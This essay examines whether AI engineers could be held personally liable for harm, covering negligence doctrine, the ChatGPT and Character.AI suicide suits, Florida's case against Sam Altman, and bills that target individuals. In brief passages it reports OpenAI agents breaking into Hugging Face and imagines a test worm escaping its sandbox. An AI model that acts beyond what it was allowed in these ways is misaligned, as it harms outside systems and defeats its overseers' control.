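# Personal legal liability for AI engineers and its likely effect on safety culture in AI labs

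## What would it mean to hold an AI engineer personally liable?

Personal liability is legal responsibility that falls on an individual, whether or not that person's employer is also responsible. Doctors, lawyers and structural engineers have faced it for generations. The people who build advanced AI systems mostly have not, because someone injured by an AI product ordinarily sues the company. Some plaintiffs and legal scholars now want individuals to be liable too, and compensation is only part of their reason. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable systems, known as frontier models. The prospect of a personal lawsuit could change how carefully their staff test those systems and how openly they discuss the results.

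Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with OpenAI's ChatGPT, which then ran on a model called GPT-4o. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, are suing several OpenAI companies in California, along with chief executive Sam Altman and ten "John Doe" employees, placeholders for executives, managers and engineers whose names they do not yet know. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would present a new model on May 14 and moved GPT-4o's launch up to May 13. It also alleges that the company then squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, which is testing for ways a system can cause harm.

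OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. TechSpot reports that the company blames misuse of the product in breach of its terms. OpenAI also says ChatGPT pointed the teenager towards help more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). No court has settled these disputes. In August 2026 a judge was still approving the plaintiffs' team of lawyers for the coordinated ChatGPT cases (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

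Suppose a court does ask who was careless. If the family is right about the facts, the candidates include the chief executive who set the release date, the manager who cut the test plan to fit it, the evaluators who ran a week of tests instead of months, and whoever wrote the instructions for how the model should handle talk of self-harm.

### Negligence and its four elements

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take the care the law requires. It is part of tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever injured them. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), the law professor Bryan Choi breaks a negligence claim into duty, breach, causation and injury. The plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

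Duty is the easy part of a negligence claim, and defendants seldom contest it. Everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that individuals and companies both owe this duty to anyone their activity foreseeably puts at risk, with or without a contract.

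Breach means falling below the standard of care, which is usually the care that a reasonably prudent person in the same position would have taken. Choi suggests that a court might expect an AI modeller to know what a holder of a doctorate in machine learning knows, while comparing a worker who cleans training data only with other high school or college graduates. Whether AI work deserves a different standard altogether is disputed. The Raines plead breach by saying that "a reasonable company" would have tested comprehensively before going to market, built hard stops into conversations about suicide, and verified ages. That approach works for a claim against OpenAI, but for a claim against one of the John Does, the family would have to describe a reasonable engineer and decide whether that engineer, given a week to do months of work, would have run the short test, complained, or refused.

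Causation requires that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and that the connection is not so remote or unforeseeable that blame would be unfair. OpenAI's defence of misuse and unforeseeable use disputes causation. A related argument is that the model itself breaks the causal chain by behaving unpredictably. Choi finds this argument weak, because a developer who releases a volatile system without proper controls probably remains responsible for it.

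The shortened testing raises a harder problem, because someone has to show that more time would have caught the fault. The Raines' own evidence both helps and hurts their case. From the safety summary that OpenAI published for a later model, GPT-5, they infer that the company had tested GPT-4o with single questions, and that the model scored 100 percent on the test for self-harm instructions. The score fell to 73.5 percent over several turns of conversation, which is how people actually use a chatbot. If the inference is right, another two months of single questions might have found nothing, and the carelessness was more in the design of the test than in the time allowed for it. A case against an individual evaluator would also require showing that a manager would have acted on the fault if the evaluator had found it.

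Negligence also requires an injury. In Choi's example, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but has not committed negligence in the legal sense. The same is true of an engineer who skips a test if no injury results. Bodily harm and property damage are the standard injuries, and courts often dismiss claims for lost money alone.

The Raines also plead strict liability, under which a court examines the product and plaintiffs don't have to prove carelessness. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo doubts that American courts will apply strict liability to AI makers, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which are all tasks that individual people are responsible for.

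Vicarious liability makes an employer responsible for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The employee remains liable too, so a victim can in principle sue both, but in practice has every reason to pursue the company, which has the money. Choi expects employers to buy insurance and to defend their staff in court. Employers could also classify data workers and others as independent contractors and disclaim responsibility for what they do, which would leave some of the least powerful people in the chain with no employer to share the liability.

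### Four ways to reach a person

Van der Merwe and colleagues list damages suits, regulators' fines and, in egregious cases, criminal sanctions as forms of personal liability. People in licensed occupations can also lose their licence.

| Route | Who starts it | Must someone be hurt first? | What the person can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil damages | The injured person or the family | Yes | Money, less whatever an employer or insurer pays |
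| Loss of a licence | A professional board | No | The right to do the work |
| Regulator's fine or ban | A government agency | Usually not | Money, or the right to hold certain posts |
| Prosecution | A public prosecutor | Depends on the offence | Liberty, money, a clean record |

American AI engineers do not currently need a professional licence. Under licensure, the law allows only people admitted by a professional board to do certain work. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2025) proposes extending this rule to anyone who builds commercial AI products. Engineers would train to a common standard, prove their competence, and risk losing their licence, and with it their livelihood, if their work fell below a minimum standard of care.

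For now, regulators mostly target companies. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and penalises those that don't, but *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that the state created no new liability for the harm those incidents cause.

The routes differ in two ways that matter for safety. First, a damages suit requires an injury, while a board or an agency can act when an engineer skips a test, even if nobody is hurt. Second, a company can pay a damages award on its engineer's behalf, but the engineer must serve a prison sentence personally, and the company cannot restore a licence that a board has revoked.

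### Who does what before a release

No single engineer builds a frontier model. The work before a release falls roughly into five jobs, though companies divide it differently and one person may do two of them.

Researchers and engineers first train the model, which involves choosing and cleaning the data, running the computation that produces the model, and then shaping its behaviour in post-training. Part of this work is writing down how the model should behave. OpenAI publishes its rules as the "Model Spec", and the Raines emphasise a version published five days before GPT-4o's launch, under which the model should not "change or quit the conversation" when users brought up their mental health.

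Evaluators use automated tests and red teaming to find out what the model can do and where it goes wrong. At OpenAI, a preparedness team assesses catastrophic risks before each release; the Raines allege that this team later admitted its GPT-4o work was "squeezed". An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rulebook for managing severe risks, called for a preliminary assessment, a comprehensive one if necessary, and then a decision about which capabilities the model has.

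A safeguards team builds the protections between those capabilities and the public, such as trained refusals, input and output filters, and monitoring after launch. Its failures can be subtle. Adam Raine's parents say that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended a conversation or alerted anyone.

Security staff protect the model from theft and keep a model under test from reaching the outside world. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a case in which researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm to measure its abilities, and the worm escapes through a hole in the test environment and damages millions of machines. The harm occurs before anyone is asked to approve a release. *The Conscience Fallacy* discusses a related complaint from the evaluation group METR that developers assess danger mainly in the weeks before public release,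 although risk arises earlier, during development and internal use.

The last is management approval, which includes sign-off, a named person's recorded approval of a safety-relevant step. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic has had a "Responsible Scaling Officer" since the first version of its policy in 2023. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), centers on written risk reports and provides for outside review. According to Anthropic, since April 2026 the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its directors, can request such a review and must approve the choice of reviewers.

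The evaluator knows the most about a flaw but usually cannot stop the launch. The executive who can stop it learns about the flaw mainly from what the evaluator wrote down.

### Safety culture as something one can observe

When Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on catastrophic risk, resigned just after GPT-4o's launch, he publicly complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Here safety culture means the shared habits by which an organisation notices, reports and acts on danger, even when this takes time or money. Four of those habits leave evidence that an outsider could check.

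The first habit is raising concerns with someone who has the power to act. In the earlier version of its policy, Anthropic committed to letting employees report breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Another is stopping work, which in a lab usually means delaying a launch. According to the Raines, OpenAI had the first habit but not the second, because safety staff asked for more time and the company kept the launch date. They quote an employee who recalled that colleagues had planned the launch party before knowing whether release was safe. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats this remark.

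Reporting incidents, inside the company and to the authorities, is a third. If a lab's reports double, it may have had twice as many accidents, or its staff may be less afraid to report them. A drop in reports after a new legal threat would be just as hard to interpret.

The fourth is honest records, which are central to much of the argument over personal liability. If the family is right, an honest record of the GPT-4o testing would have stated that the team ran only one week of a much longer plan and used only single questions. Outsiders want such records when things go wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. More than a dozen state attorneys general then asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, Axios reported.

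### Would exposure help or hurt?

Sharma argues that under the threat of malpractice liability, "you don't cut it close; you steer well clear of noncompliance". Liability also gives people grounds to refuse an employer's demands. A hospital cannot order a physician to double the day's patients if that would mean substandard care, and an engineer answerable to a profession could refuse to complete a safety review in seven days on the same ground. Employers would probably pay for the insurance, as hospitals do, and so would have their own reason not to press staff into substandard work.

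Sharma also discusses how large teams dilute responsibility. When walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people, the engineer who had approved the design argued that each engineer was responsible for a separate part. The profession's conduct committee disagreed and held that whoever seals the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma wants the same rule for whoever gives final approval to an AI product, covering everything from the choice of data to red teaming.

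One argument against personal liability is that it could discourage engineers from recording safety concerns candidly. It is well established in product liability law, as *Operational Agency* (2026) notes, that a company's internal safety reports and risk analyses are admissible to prove what it knew or could have foreseen. A candid memo about a rushed test is therefore strong evidence for a plaintiff. If only the company is liable, the engineer who wrote the memo risks little. If the engineer is liable too, the memo is also evidence against them, and it is safer to word it vaguely or raise the concern by phone. Lawyers and doctors call this defensive documentation, which means writing, withholding or wording records mainly with a future lawsuit in mind. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) find in *Catastrophic Liability* that labs are already so opaque about testing and governance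 that liability is hard to establish. Fear among staff could make labs more opaque and weaken victims' claims against the company as well as the engineer.

Personal liability may also drive people out of the jobs where they are most useful. The Raines define their John Doe defendants as employees who "participated in, directed, and/or authorized" the shortened testing. Read literally, that includes an evaluator who objected to the schedule, lost the argument and then did what testing the week allowed, but not a colleague who worked on the model's voice that month and never thought about safety. Someone choosing between the two teams could conclude that safety work carries more legal risk and avoid it. Those who stayed might turn to defensive practice, work done or avoided mainly to reduce legal exposure, such as favoring tests on which the model scores 100 percent because the results would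 look good in a lawsuit.

Opponents of personal liability can accept all this and still support liability for companies. Calo expects negligence law to push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security, and that can happen without suing engineers. Sharma's supporters reply that a company's liability gives engineers no grounds of their own for refusing an order, and that a rule aimed at the final approver would leave evaluators exempt. But an approver who is liable for everything will want documentation from everyone below them, and will have reason to prefer documentation that is reassuring.

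Both camps assume that people respond to the threat of personal liability, but they disagree about which response is easiest for them. Someone who can delay a launch can protect themselves by doing so, while an evaluator without that power can put less in writing or ask for a transfer.

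## Can an AI engineer be sued or prosecuted today?

In the United States, employees are liable for the wrongs they personally commit at work, even if they were following instructions. This rule appears in section 7.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the common law that courts often follow. A delivery driver who carelessly hits someone is liable even if the company set the schedule. The rule also applies to people who write software.

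Under Section 7.02, an employee is liable to an outsider only for breaching a duty owed to that outsider, so breaking the employer's own rules is not enough. An engineer who skips a test that company policy requires has wronged the company, which may dismiss them. An injured user would have to show that the engineer also failed to take reasonable care towards users. The policy would be useful evidence of what reasonable care involved, but would not settle the matter.

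### Why plaintiffs seldom sue software developers

The main reason to sue only the employer is money, since the employer is liable too and can pay. Suing the engineer as well means proving what one member of a large team did, to win damages that the engineer probably can't afford and that the employer may cover anyway (indemnification).

Strict product liability, where it applies, also falls on the company, as the business that manufactures, sells or commercially leases the product. A staff engineer does none of these things on their own account, so a plaintiff suing one has to prove carelessness.

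The economic loss rule has kept many software disputes out of negligence law. Under this rule, someone who has lost only money generally has to rely on a contract. Most software failures cause only financial losses, such as when a payroll system miscalculates or a database loses a week of orders. The customer's contract is with the vendor, not the programmers, and often caps what the vendor owes.

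American courts have declined to recognise a tort of "computer malpractice". Some customers have argued for one on the grounds that programmers, like doctors, owe a professional's duty to anyone who relies on their skill. In an early case, *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal judge in New Jersey reasoned that an activity does not carry greater liability just because it is technically complex and important to business.

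Neither doctrine gives much protection to a chatbot maker whose user has died, because the loss is not merely financial and the bereaved family can plead ordinary negligence without any special tort for programmers. The recent AI suits therefore test the basic rule more directly than decades of software litigation did.

### The founders in the Character.AI case

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, shot himself in February 2024. Moments earlier, he had been exchanging messages with a chatbot on the company's app, Character.AI, where users talk to fictional characters.

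Both founders were engineers. Garcia alleged that they had developed a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google, that Google refused in 2021 to release it publicly, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that they left that November to start their own company. She also alleged that they "personally coded and designed a substantial portion" of Character.AI's model. Plaintiffs in AI cases rarely describe a named person's technical work so directly.

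Shazeer and De Freitas, the company's founders, were still defendants after Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the motions to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), but she decided less about them than that suggests. The founders did not live in Florida and argued that the court had no power over them. Garcia conceded that neither Florida's statute on out-of-state defendants nor constitutional due process gave the court that power directly. She relied instead on an exception for shareholders who are a company's "alter ego", meaning that the company has no real existence apart from them.

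To use the exception, a plaintiff must allege that the shareholders dominated the company completely, that they used the corporate form fraudulently or for an improper purpose, and that this misuse caused the injury. Conway found that Garcia's allegations "conceivably could support" such a theory. Garcia had alleged that the founders directed the company's staff, wrote much of the model, and set up the company to get around Google's safety protocols, then returned to Google in a 2024 deal that left behind "a shell of a company". Google paid $2.7 billion in that deal for a licence to the model.

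The founders' sworn statements had not addressed the alter-ego theory, because Garcia's complaint never used the term. Conway denied their motion without prejudice, so they could file it again, but first she gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on that theory.

The founders also argued that the negligence claims failed because Garcia had not alleged that they "participated in or directed" the careless conduct. Conway dealt with this in a footnote. Any power she had over the two men depended on treating the company's acts as theirs, so she made no separate finding about what either had done.

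That reasoning would be of little use against a staff engineer, because someone with a salary and some stock options is not the company's alter ego, however much of the model they wrote. A plaintiff would have to sue in a state whose courts have jurisdiction over the engineer, usually the engineer's home state, and prove that the engineer was personally careless.

Other parts of the ruling would help such a plaintiff. Conway held that the defendants owed a duty of care because, by releasing the app, they had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She was also not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. That defence could have ended most of the case against all the defendants, including the founders.

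The case never reached the question of personal fault because Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, both founders and Google, according to a court filing of January 7, 2026 (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The agreement was "in principle" and also covered several other families' suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). Both founders had gone back to work at Google.

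### The unnamed employees in the ChatGPT cases

The Raines sued in California, where Altman lives and OpenAI has its headquarters, so they didn't need the alter-ego theory. Edelson PC's amended complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, defines the ten John Doe employees to include people involved in the shortened testing, people who overrode recommendations to delay the launch, and people who put features that drive engagement ahead of suicide prevention. An engineer who worked on ChatGPT's memory or its warm tone might fit the last description without having done any safety testing.

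Doe pleading is routine in California. Section 474 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure lets plaintiffs who don't know a defendant's name use a fictitious one and correct it later. This mainly gives them more time. California gives relatives two years to sue over a negligent death, and for the Raines that period ends in April 2027. If they learn from OpenAI's internal documents in 2028 that a particular manager cut the test plan, they can substitute that manager for a Doe. The court will generally treat the manager as a defendant from the original filing date, provided the Raines really didn't know the manager's identity or role when they sued.

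Until that happens, the device has almost no effect on the people it describes. Nobody serves papers on a Doe, and the employee has no duty to respond and may not know that the description fits. Many California complaints list Does as a precaution and never fill in the names, so listing them is weak evidence of a plan to pursue engineers. The Raines' complaint is more pointed than most because it refers specifically to employees and alleges what they did.

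Section 7.02 also limits this claim. Much of the accusation is that the Does violated OpenAI's own "established protocols". To win against one of them, the family would have to show that shortening the testing was careless towards users and that this person had enough say in it to be at fault.

Lawyers in later cases have been inconsistent about including employees. In December 2025, Tech Justice Law, representing another ChatGPT user, accused three OpenAI companies and Altman in its *A. Brooks Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025). The group said that Altman "personally directed the reckless strategy" of rushing to market, but it listed no Doe defendants. Its lawyers again left employees out of the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* in June 2026.

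A month later, Tech Justice Law's *Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* brought back the John Doe employees, reproducing the Raines' paragraph on them almost word for word. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, alleges that ChatGPT advised him to keep resting in a recliner instead of seeking medical help, and that he nearly died in July 2025 of blood clots in both lungs. His lawyers accuse the Does of having "deprioritized suicide-prevention safeguards", which has no obvious connection to his injury. If they named a real engineer in place of a Doe, they would have to link that person's decisions in May 2024 to medical advice that ChatGPT gave a year later.

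A woman suing OpenAI anonymously alleges something closer to an ordinary mistake by one employee. She says OpenAI had deactivated the account of her former boyfriend, who was stalking her, but a human member of the safety team reviewed the account the next day, decided the deactivation was a mistake and restored his access. According to her, the account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and chat logs that named people he was targeting. If her account is right, one person made one decision with the warning signs visible, and negligence law covers that much more easily than a shortened test schedule. The legal risk would also fall on someone working through a queue of flagged accounts, who probably had no say over how many reviewers the company hired or how long each review could take.

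### Florida's case against Sam Altman

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has gone further than any private plaintiff in pursuing one named person. On June 1, 2026, he sued five OpenAI entities and Altman in *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), which does not include unnamed employees as defendants. He asks the court to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct as founder and CEO".

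The claims rest mainly on Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and on public nuisance, a wrong against the community as a whole. Uthmeier argues that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was neither. He can therefore base his case on advertisements and product decisions that affected millions of Floridians, without tracing a particular death to a particular decision. He has brought ten counts and can seek up to $10,000 for each violation of the trade practices law, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

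Unlike Garcia, who had to reach Character.AI's founders through their company, Uthmeier bases his claim against Altman on Altman's own acts. He alleges that Altman has "personally chosen which ChatGPT features are greenlit", taken part in or approved the deceptive conduct, and benefited from it. If a court accepts that theory, the state won't need to show that OpenAI is a sham. In principle the theory extends to employees below the chief executive, because Uthmeier's wording covers people who took part in "creating" or "delivering" the conduct as well as those who approved it. A marketing manager who wrote a false safety claim would fit that wording better than an engineer who trained the model.

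No court has yet ruled on Altman's personal liability. In September 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On September 28 Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) listed both the suit and the motion as still undecided in November.

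The injunction could matter more to engineers than the damages claim. Under the usual American rule, an injunction against a company also binds officers and employees who know about it. An engineer who knowingly violated the order by continuing to train a model could be punished for contempt of court, even without having been a defendant.

### The criminal inquiry

Uthmeier is also considering prosecution. Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025, asked ChatGPT beforehand which gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busy, according to Uthmeier's summary of the chat logs. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) points out that Florida treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as being as responsible as the person who commits it.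 OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers available across the internet and had not encouraged anything illegal.

The stated question is whether the company is criminally responsible, but Uthmeier has also spoken about individuals. He said in NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) that investigators would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". He added that if individuals knew such events might happen and still put profit first, "people need to be held accountable".

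In line with that interest, he has subpoenaed OpenAI for organisation charts showing executives, department heads and senior managers, and for a list of all employees working on ChatGPT, with their titles or roles, on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. That list would include engineers, for whom the private plaintiffs have only placeholders.

Convicting anyone on it would be hard. Florida prosecutors ordinarily have to show that an accomplice intended the crime to happen. An engineer who had never heard of Ikner and was trying to build a useful chatbot did not intend a shooting. What someone "should have done" matters in negligence law, but carelessness does not make a person an accomplice. Uthmeier has acknowledged that the inquiry is in uncharted territory and that he isn't sure OpenAI is criminally liable. In late September it was still an inquiry into possible charges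 (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

An investigation into who knew about a danger may lead first to the people who noticed it. NPR, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's systems flagged the alleged attacker's account months before a February 2026 mass shooting in British Columbia. Some employees were alarmed enough to consider telling the police, but the company decided against it. Those employees' knowledge would be the easiest to prove, although they seem to have behaved better than anyone else involved. A sensible prosecutor would treat them as witnesses, but they cannot be sure of that in advance.

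The new legislation Uthmeier has sought targets companies. In September he asked for technology firms to face heavy fines, compensate victims and accept outside monitors when their chatbots are involved in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, appears to have sued only OpenAI, and no individuals, over the July break-in at Hugging Face. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, mentions no other defendant. In the suit, filed in November 2026, Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. OpenAI says that every major lab has identified the same problem and that he is singling it out. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the risky models.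 The company is the natural defendant for those remedies, since no engineer could restructure its testing or hand back its earnings.

### Laws and bills that reach individuals

Legislators can avoid the difficulties of negligence law by writing personal duties or crimes into statute. U.S. legislators have proposed this for AI several times but have usually backed down.

Early drafts of California's Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 proposal to regulate the largest AI models, required a company's chief technology officer or a more senior officer to certify its compliance every year under penalty of perjury. Perjury requires a knowingly false statement, so an honest mistake would not have counted, though opponents warned that developers could go to prison for one. Their worry was understandable, because the officer would have been swearing to precautions on systems whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.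 The bill's backers removed the perjury clause in August 2024 and kept civil penalties, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The frontier AI law that California passed in 2025 puts its fines on companies.

Tennessee considered a much harsher approach. The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 1455 / Senate Bill 1493* (2026) would have made it a Class A felony, which in Tennessee carries 15 to 60 years in prison, to knowingly train AI to do certain things. The offence covered "an individual" as well as companies, according to the summary in LegiList's *HB 1455* (2026). The prohibited training included teaching AI to encourage suicide or homicide, but also to provide emotional support through open-ended conversation or act as a companion. The National Law Review objected that the bill also covered training a system to simulate a human being's appearance, voice or mannerisms,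 which nearly every popular chatbot does to some extent.

Of these proposals, this one came closest to criminalising an engineer's ordinary work, because post-training staff knowingly decide how warmly a model responds to an upset user. In April 2026 legislators replaced the whole text, including the felony, with an order for a state advisory commission to study AI, and the House passed that version by 88 votes to 0. The governor signed it on May 22, and the study is due by January 31, 2027, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1493* (2026).

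In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems that have certain "precursor" traits, and would allow prison terms of up to 20 years. It has not become law. Like Tennessee's original bill, it would make building such a system a crime in itself, so a prosecutor would not need to show that anyone was harmed.

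China already punishes individuals, mostly with fines. Its 2021 Personal Information Protection Law allows regulators in serious cases to fine the people directly responsible up to 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000) and temporarily bar them from senior posts. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services rely on this and similar laws for their penalties. Regulators used such powers in 2022 to fine the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan over its handling of data, and its chairman and president 1 million yuan each. That is the best-known case, though it did not involve AI. The people "directly responsible" could include an engineer, but in Didi's case regulators fined the two top executives.

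Italy's AI law, in force since October 2025, directly created one new offence. Anyone who harms a person by spreading AI-falsified images, video or voices of them without their consent faces one to five years in prison. The offence targets whoever distributes the fake, not the people who built the tool.

Another provision of the same law could matter more to labs. It authorised the Italian government to create, by decree, an offence of failing to adopt or update safety measures when producing, marketing or professionally using AI, where the failure puts lives, public safety or national security in concrete danger. Either intent or negligence would be enough for a conviction. The offence would cover something close to the rushed test alleged in the Raines' complaint, even if nobody was hurt. The 2025 law sets only the outline, so who inside a company would be liable depends on how the decree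 defines the offence.

### Who gets named

Across the main American suits, plaintiffs have named three people, all of them founders.

| Suit | Individuals named | Unnamed employees |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas | None |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Sam Altman | Ten |
| Brooks v. OpenAI | Sam Altman | None listed |
| Lines v. OpenAI | Sam Altman | None |
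| Winters v. OpenAI | Sam Altman | Ten |
| Florida v. OpenAI | Sam Altman | None |
| California v. OpenAI | None reported | None reported |

Shazeer and De Freitas were engineers, but Garcia's argument for keeping them in a Florida court depended on their control of the company. Altman is being sued because plaintiffs say he chose the launch date and approved the features.

This is partly because outsiders can see more of what executives do. A chief executive announces products and gives interviews, and former colleagues talk to reporters about him. Florida's lawyers cite a New Yorker article about Altman that drew on more than a hundred interviews. The press rarely reports who wrote a self-harm evaluation. A plaintiff usually learns that only from internal documents, after a case has survived the early motions. Garcia's case settled before any court examined what the founders had personally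 done.

It is also partly a matter of fault. If the Raines are right, Altman chose not to give the testers more time, and the testers could only ask for it. Legal pressure is most likely to change a release date when it falls on the person with that power. For a staff engineer in December 2026, the more likely burden is having to hand over messages and testify about someone else's decision.

That could change without a new statute. If the Raines' case reaches the exchange of internal documents, their lawyers may learn who shortened the test plan, who objected and who wrote the instructions on self-harm. They will then have to decide whether to add any of those people as defendants alongside OpenAI and its chief executive.

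## What would count as negligence by someone working on a frontier model?

To put a real engineer in place of a John Doe, the Raines' lawyers would have to describe what a careful engineer would have done differently. Choi thinks courts should decide AI cases on this kind of argument. He writes that most approaches to AI safety concentrate on the technology and ignore the workers who design, test and maintain it. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets some obligations according to how much computing power went into a model. Product liability focuses on unsafe features. Strict liability, or treating AI like a child or a wild animal, lets a court decide a case without looking at how people built the system. Choi thinks this lets AI engineers "dissociate themselves from the harms they impose on others".

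A negligence claim returns attention to the people working on the model, because the plaintiff has to show that someone was careless. Choi wants fault to be the starting point for AI accountability, though he accepts that many harms will go uncompensated because a claim fails if any of the four elements of negligence is missing. His approach only works if courts can tell careful AI work from careless work.

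### Reasonable care and customary care

The usual standard, reasonable care, depends on how people should behave, which may be better than how they usually do. A hobbyist who trains models isn't excused by not knowing a common technique, but Choi would not expect anyone to apply cutting-edge research that few people have put into practice.

Following industry practice does not guarantee protection from liability either. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs had lost their barges in a storm that a weather broadcast would have warned their crews about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

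Doctors and lawyers usually answer to a different standard, customary care. They are negligent only if they depart from accepted practice in their profession, and jurors may not decide that the accepted practice is itself careless. Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) explains that expert witnesses normally have to establish what the custom is, and that a method favoured by only a minority of practitioners can still satisfy it. In many states a member of the profession must certify that a claim has merit before a court will hear it. Choi stresses that customary care is not a higher standard, nor a reward for prestige, since medicine and law had little prestige when courts developed it. Some patients die whatever the doctor does, and without this protection jurors would find it too easy to blame the doctor.

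According to Choi, an occupation deserves this treatment if uncertain science forces its practitioners to use a lot of judgement and makes bad outcomes unavoidable, and if society needs the service anyway. He thinks harm from AI is unavoidable but is less sure that the other conditions are met. AI modellers pick many settings by trial and error, but from a fairly narrow range, and they often reuse other people's choices. Their errors are also easier to measure than those in ordinary software, and AI was not yet essential when he was writing. He therefore preferred strict liability for the near term, and later reasonable care where experts could agree and customary care where they could not. In his Lawfare essay of the same year, he was more favourable to customary care because AI practices were changing too fast for a single standard.

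The choice between customary care and reasonable care would matter a great deal to an individual engineer. Boone reports that OpenAI has responded to California's lawsuit by saying that every major lab has identified the same problem. An engineer who ran tests the way other labs did would have a good defence under customary care, but under reasonable care a jury could conclude that all the labs were careless. Even customary care wouldn't protect conduct so bad that jurors could recognise it without an expert, and defendants would have to explain in court what their industry's practice is.

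Professional status would also expose engineers to more claims. Choi notes that the economic loss rule doesn't apply to malpractice, and that professionals can't use a contract to escape liability for it. A business that lost only money might then be able to sue an engineer whom the ordinary rules would protect.

Choi says AI developers could remain ordinary employees and rely on their employers for insurance and legal defence, or courts could treat them as professionals, each with an individual or group malpractice policy. No such policy existed in 2024, so insurers would have to experiment with the price. Choi doesn't think professional status requires a licence, though many commentators would add one.

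### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Frontier systems run on foundation models, which companies train on enormous amounts of data and then adapt to many uses. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, defends applying negligence law to these models, with reservations, although most legal scholars have thought it a poor fit for AI. Ramakrishnan uses "developer" to mean the company, so his argument supports suing individuals only indirectly.

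One argument for negligence law is that it covers more situations than product liability. Product liability mainly covers things a company sells or distributes, so it may not apply when a lab uses a model internally or a thief steals one. The general duty to take reasonable care covers both. Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence law lets courts consider a model's benefits. Suppose a model can find security flaws in code. Under strict liability, its maker would pay whenever a criminal misused that ability, even if many other users had protected themselves with it, so the maker might withhold the feature. Under negligence, a court can consider whether releasing it was reasonable.

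Ramakrishnan acknowledges two gaps in negligence law. A customer defrauded by an AI sales agent would often have no remedy, because the loss is only financial, so he wants courts to extend the duty of care to such cases. A family whose child died after a chatbot encouraged suicide would have to find evidence of carelessness inside the company, which is slow and expensive, so he would let a jury infer carelessness from the chatbot's behaviour alone. That would help the family against the company but hardly at all against an engineer, because the behaviour may suggest that somebody was careless without showing who.

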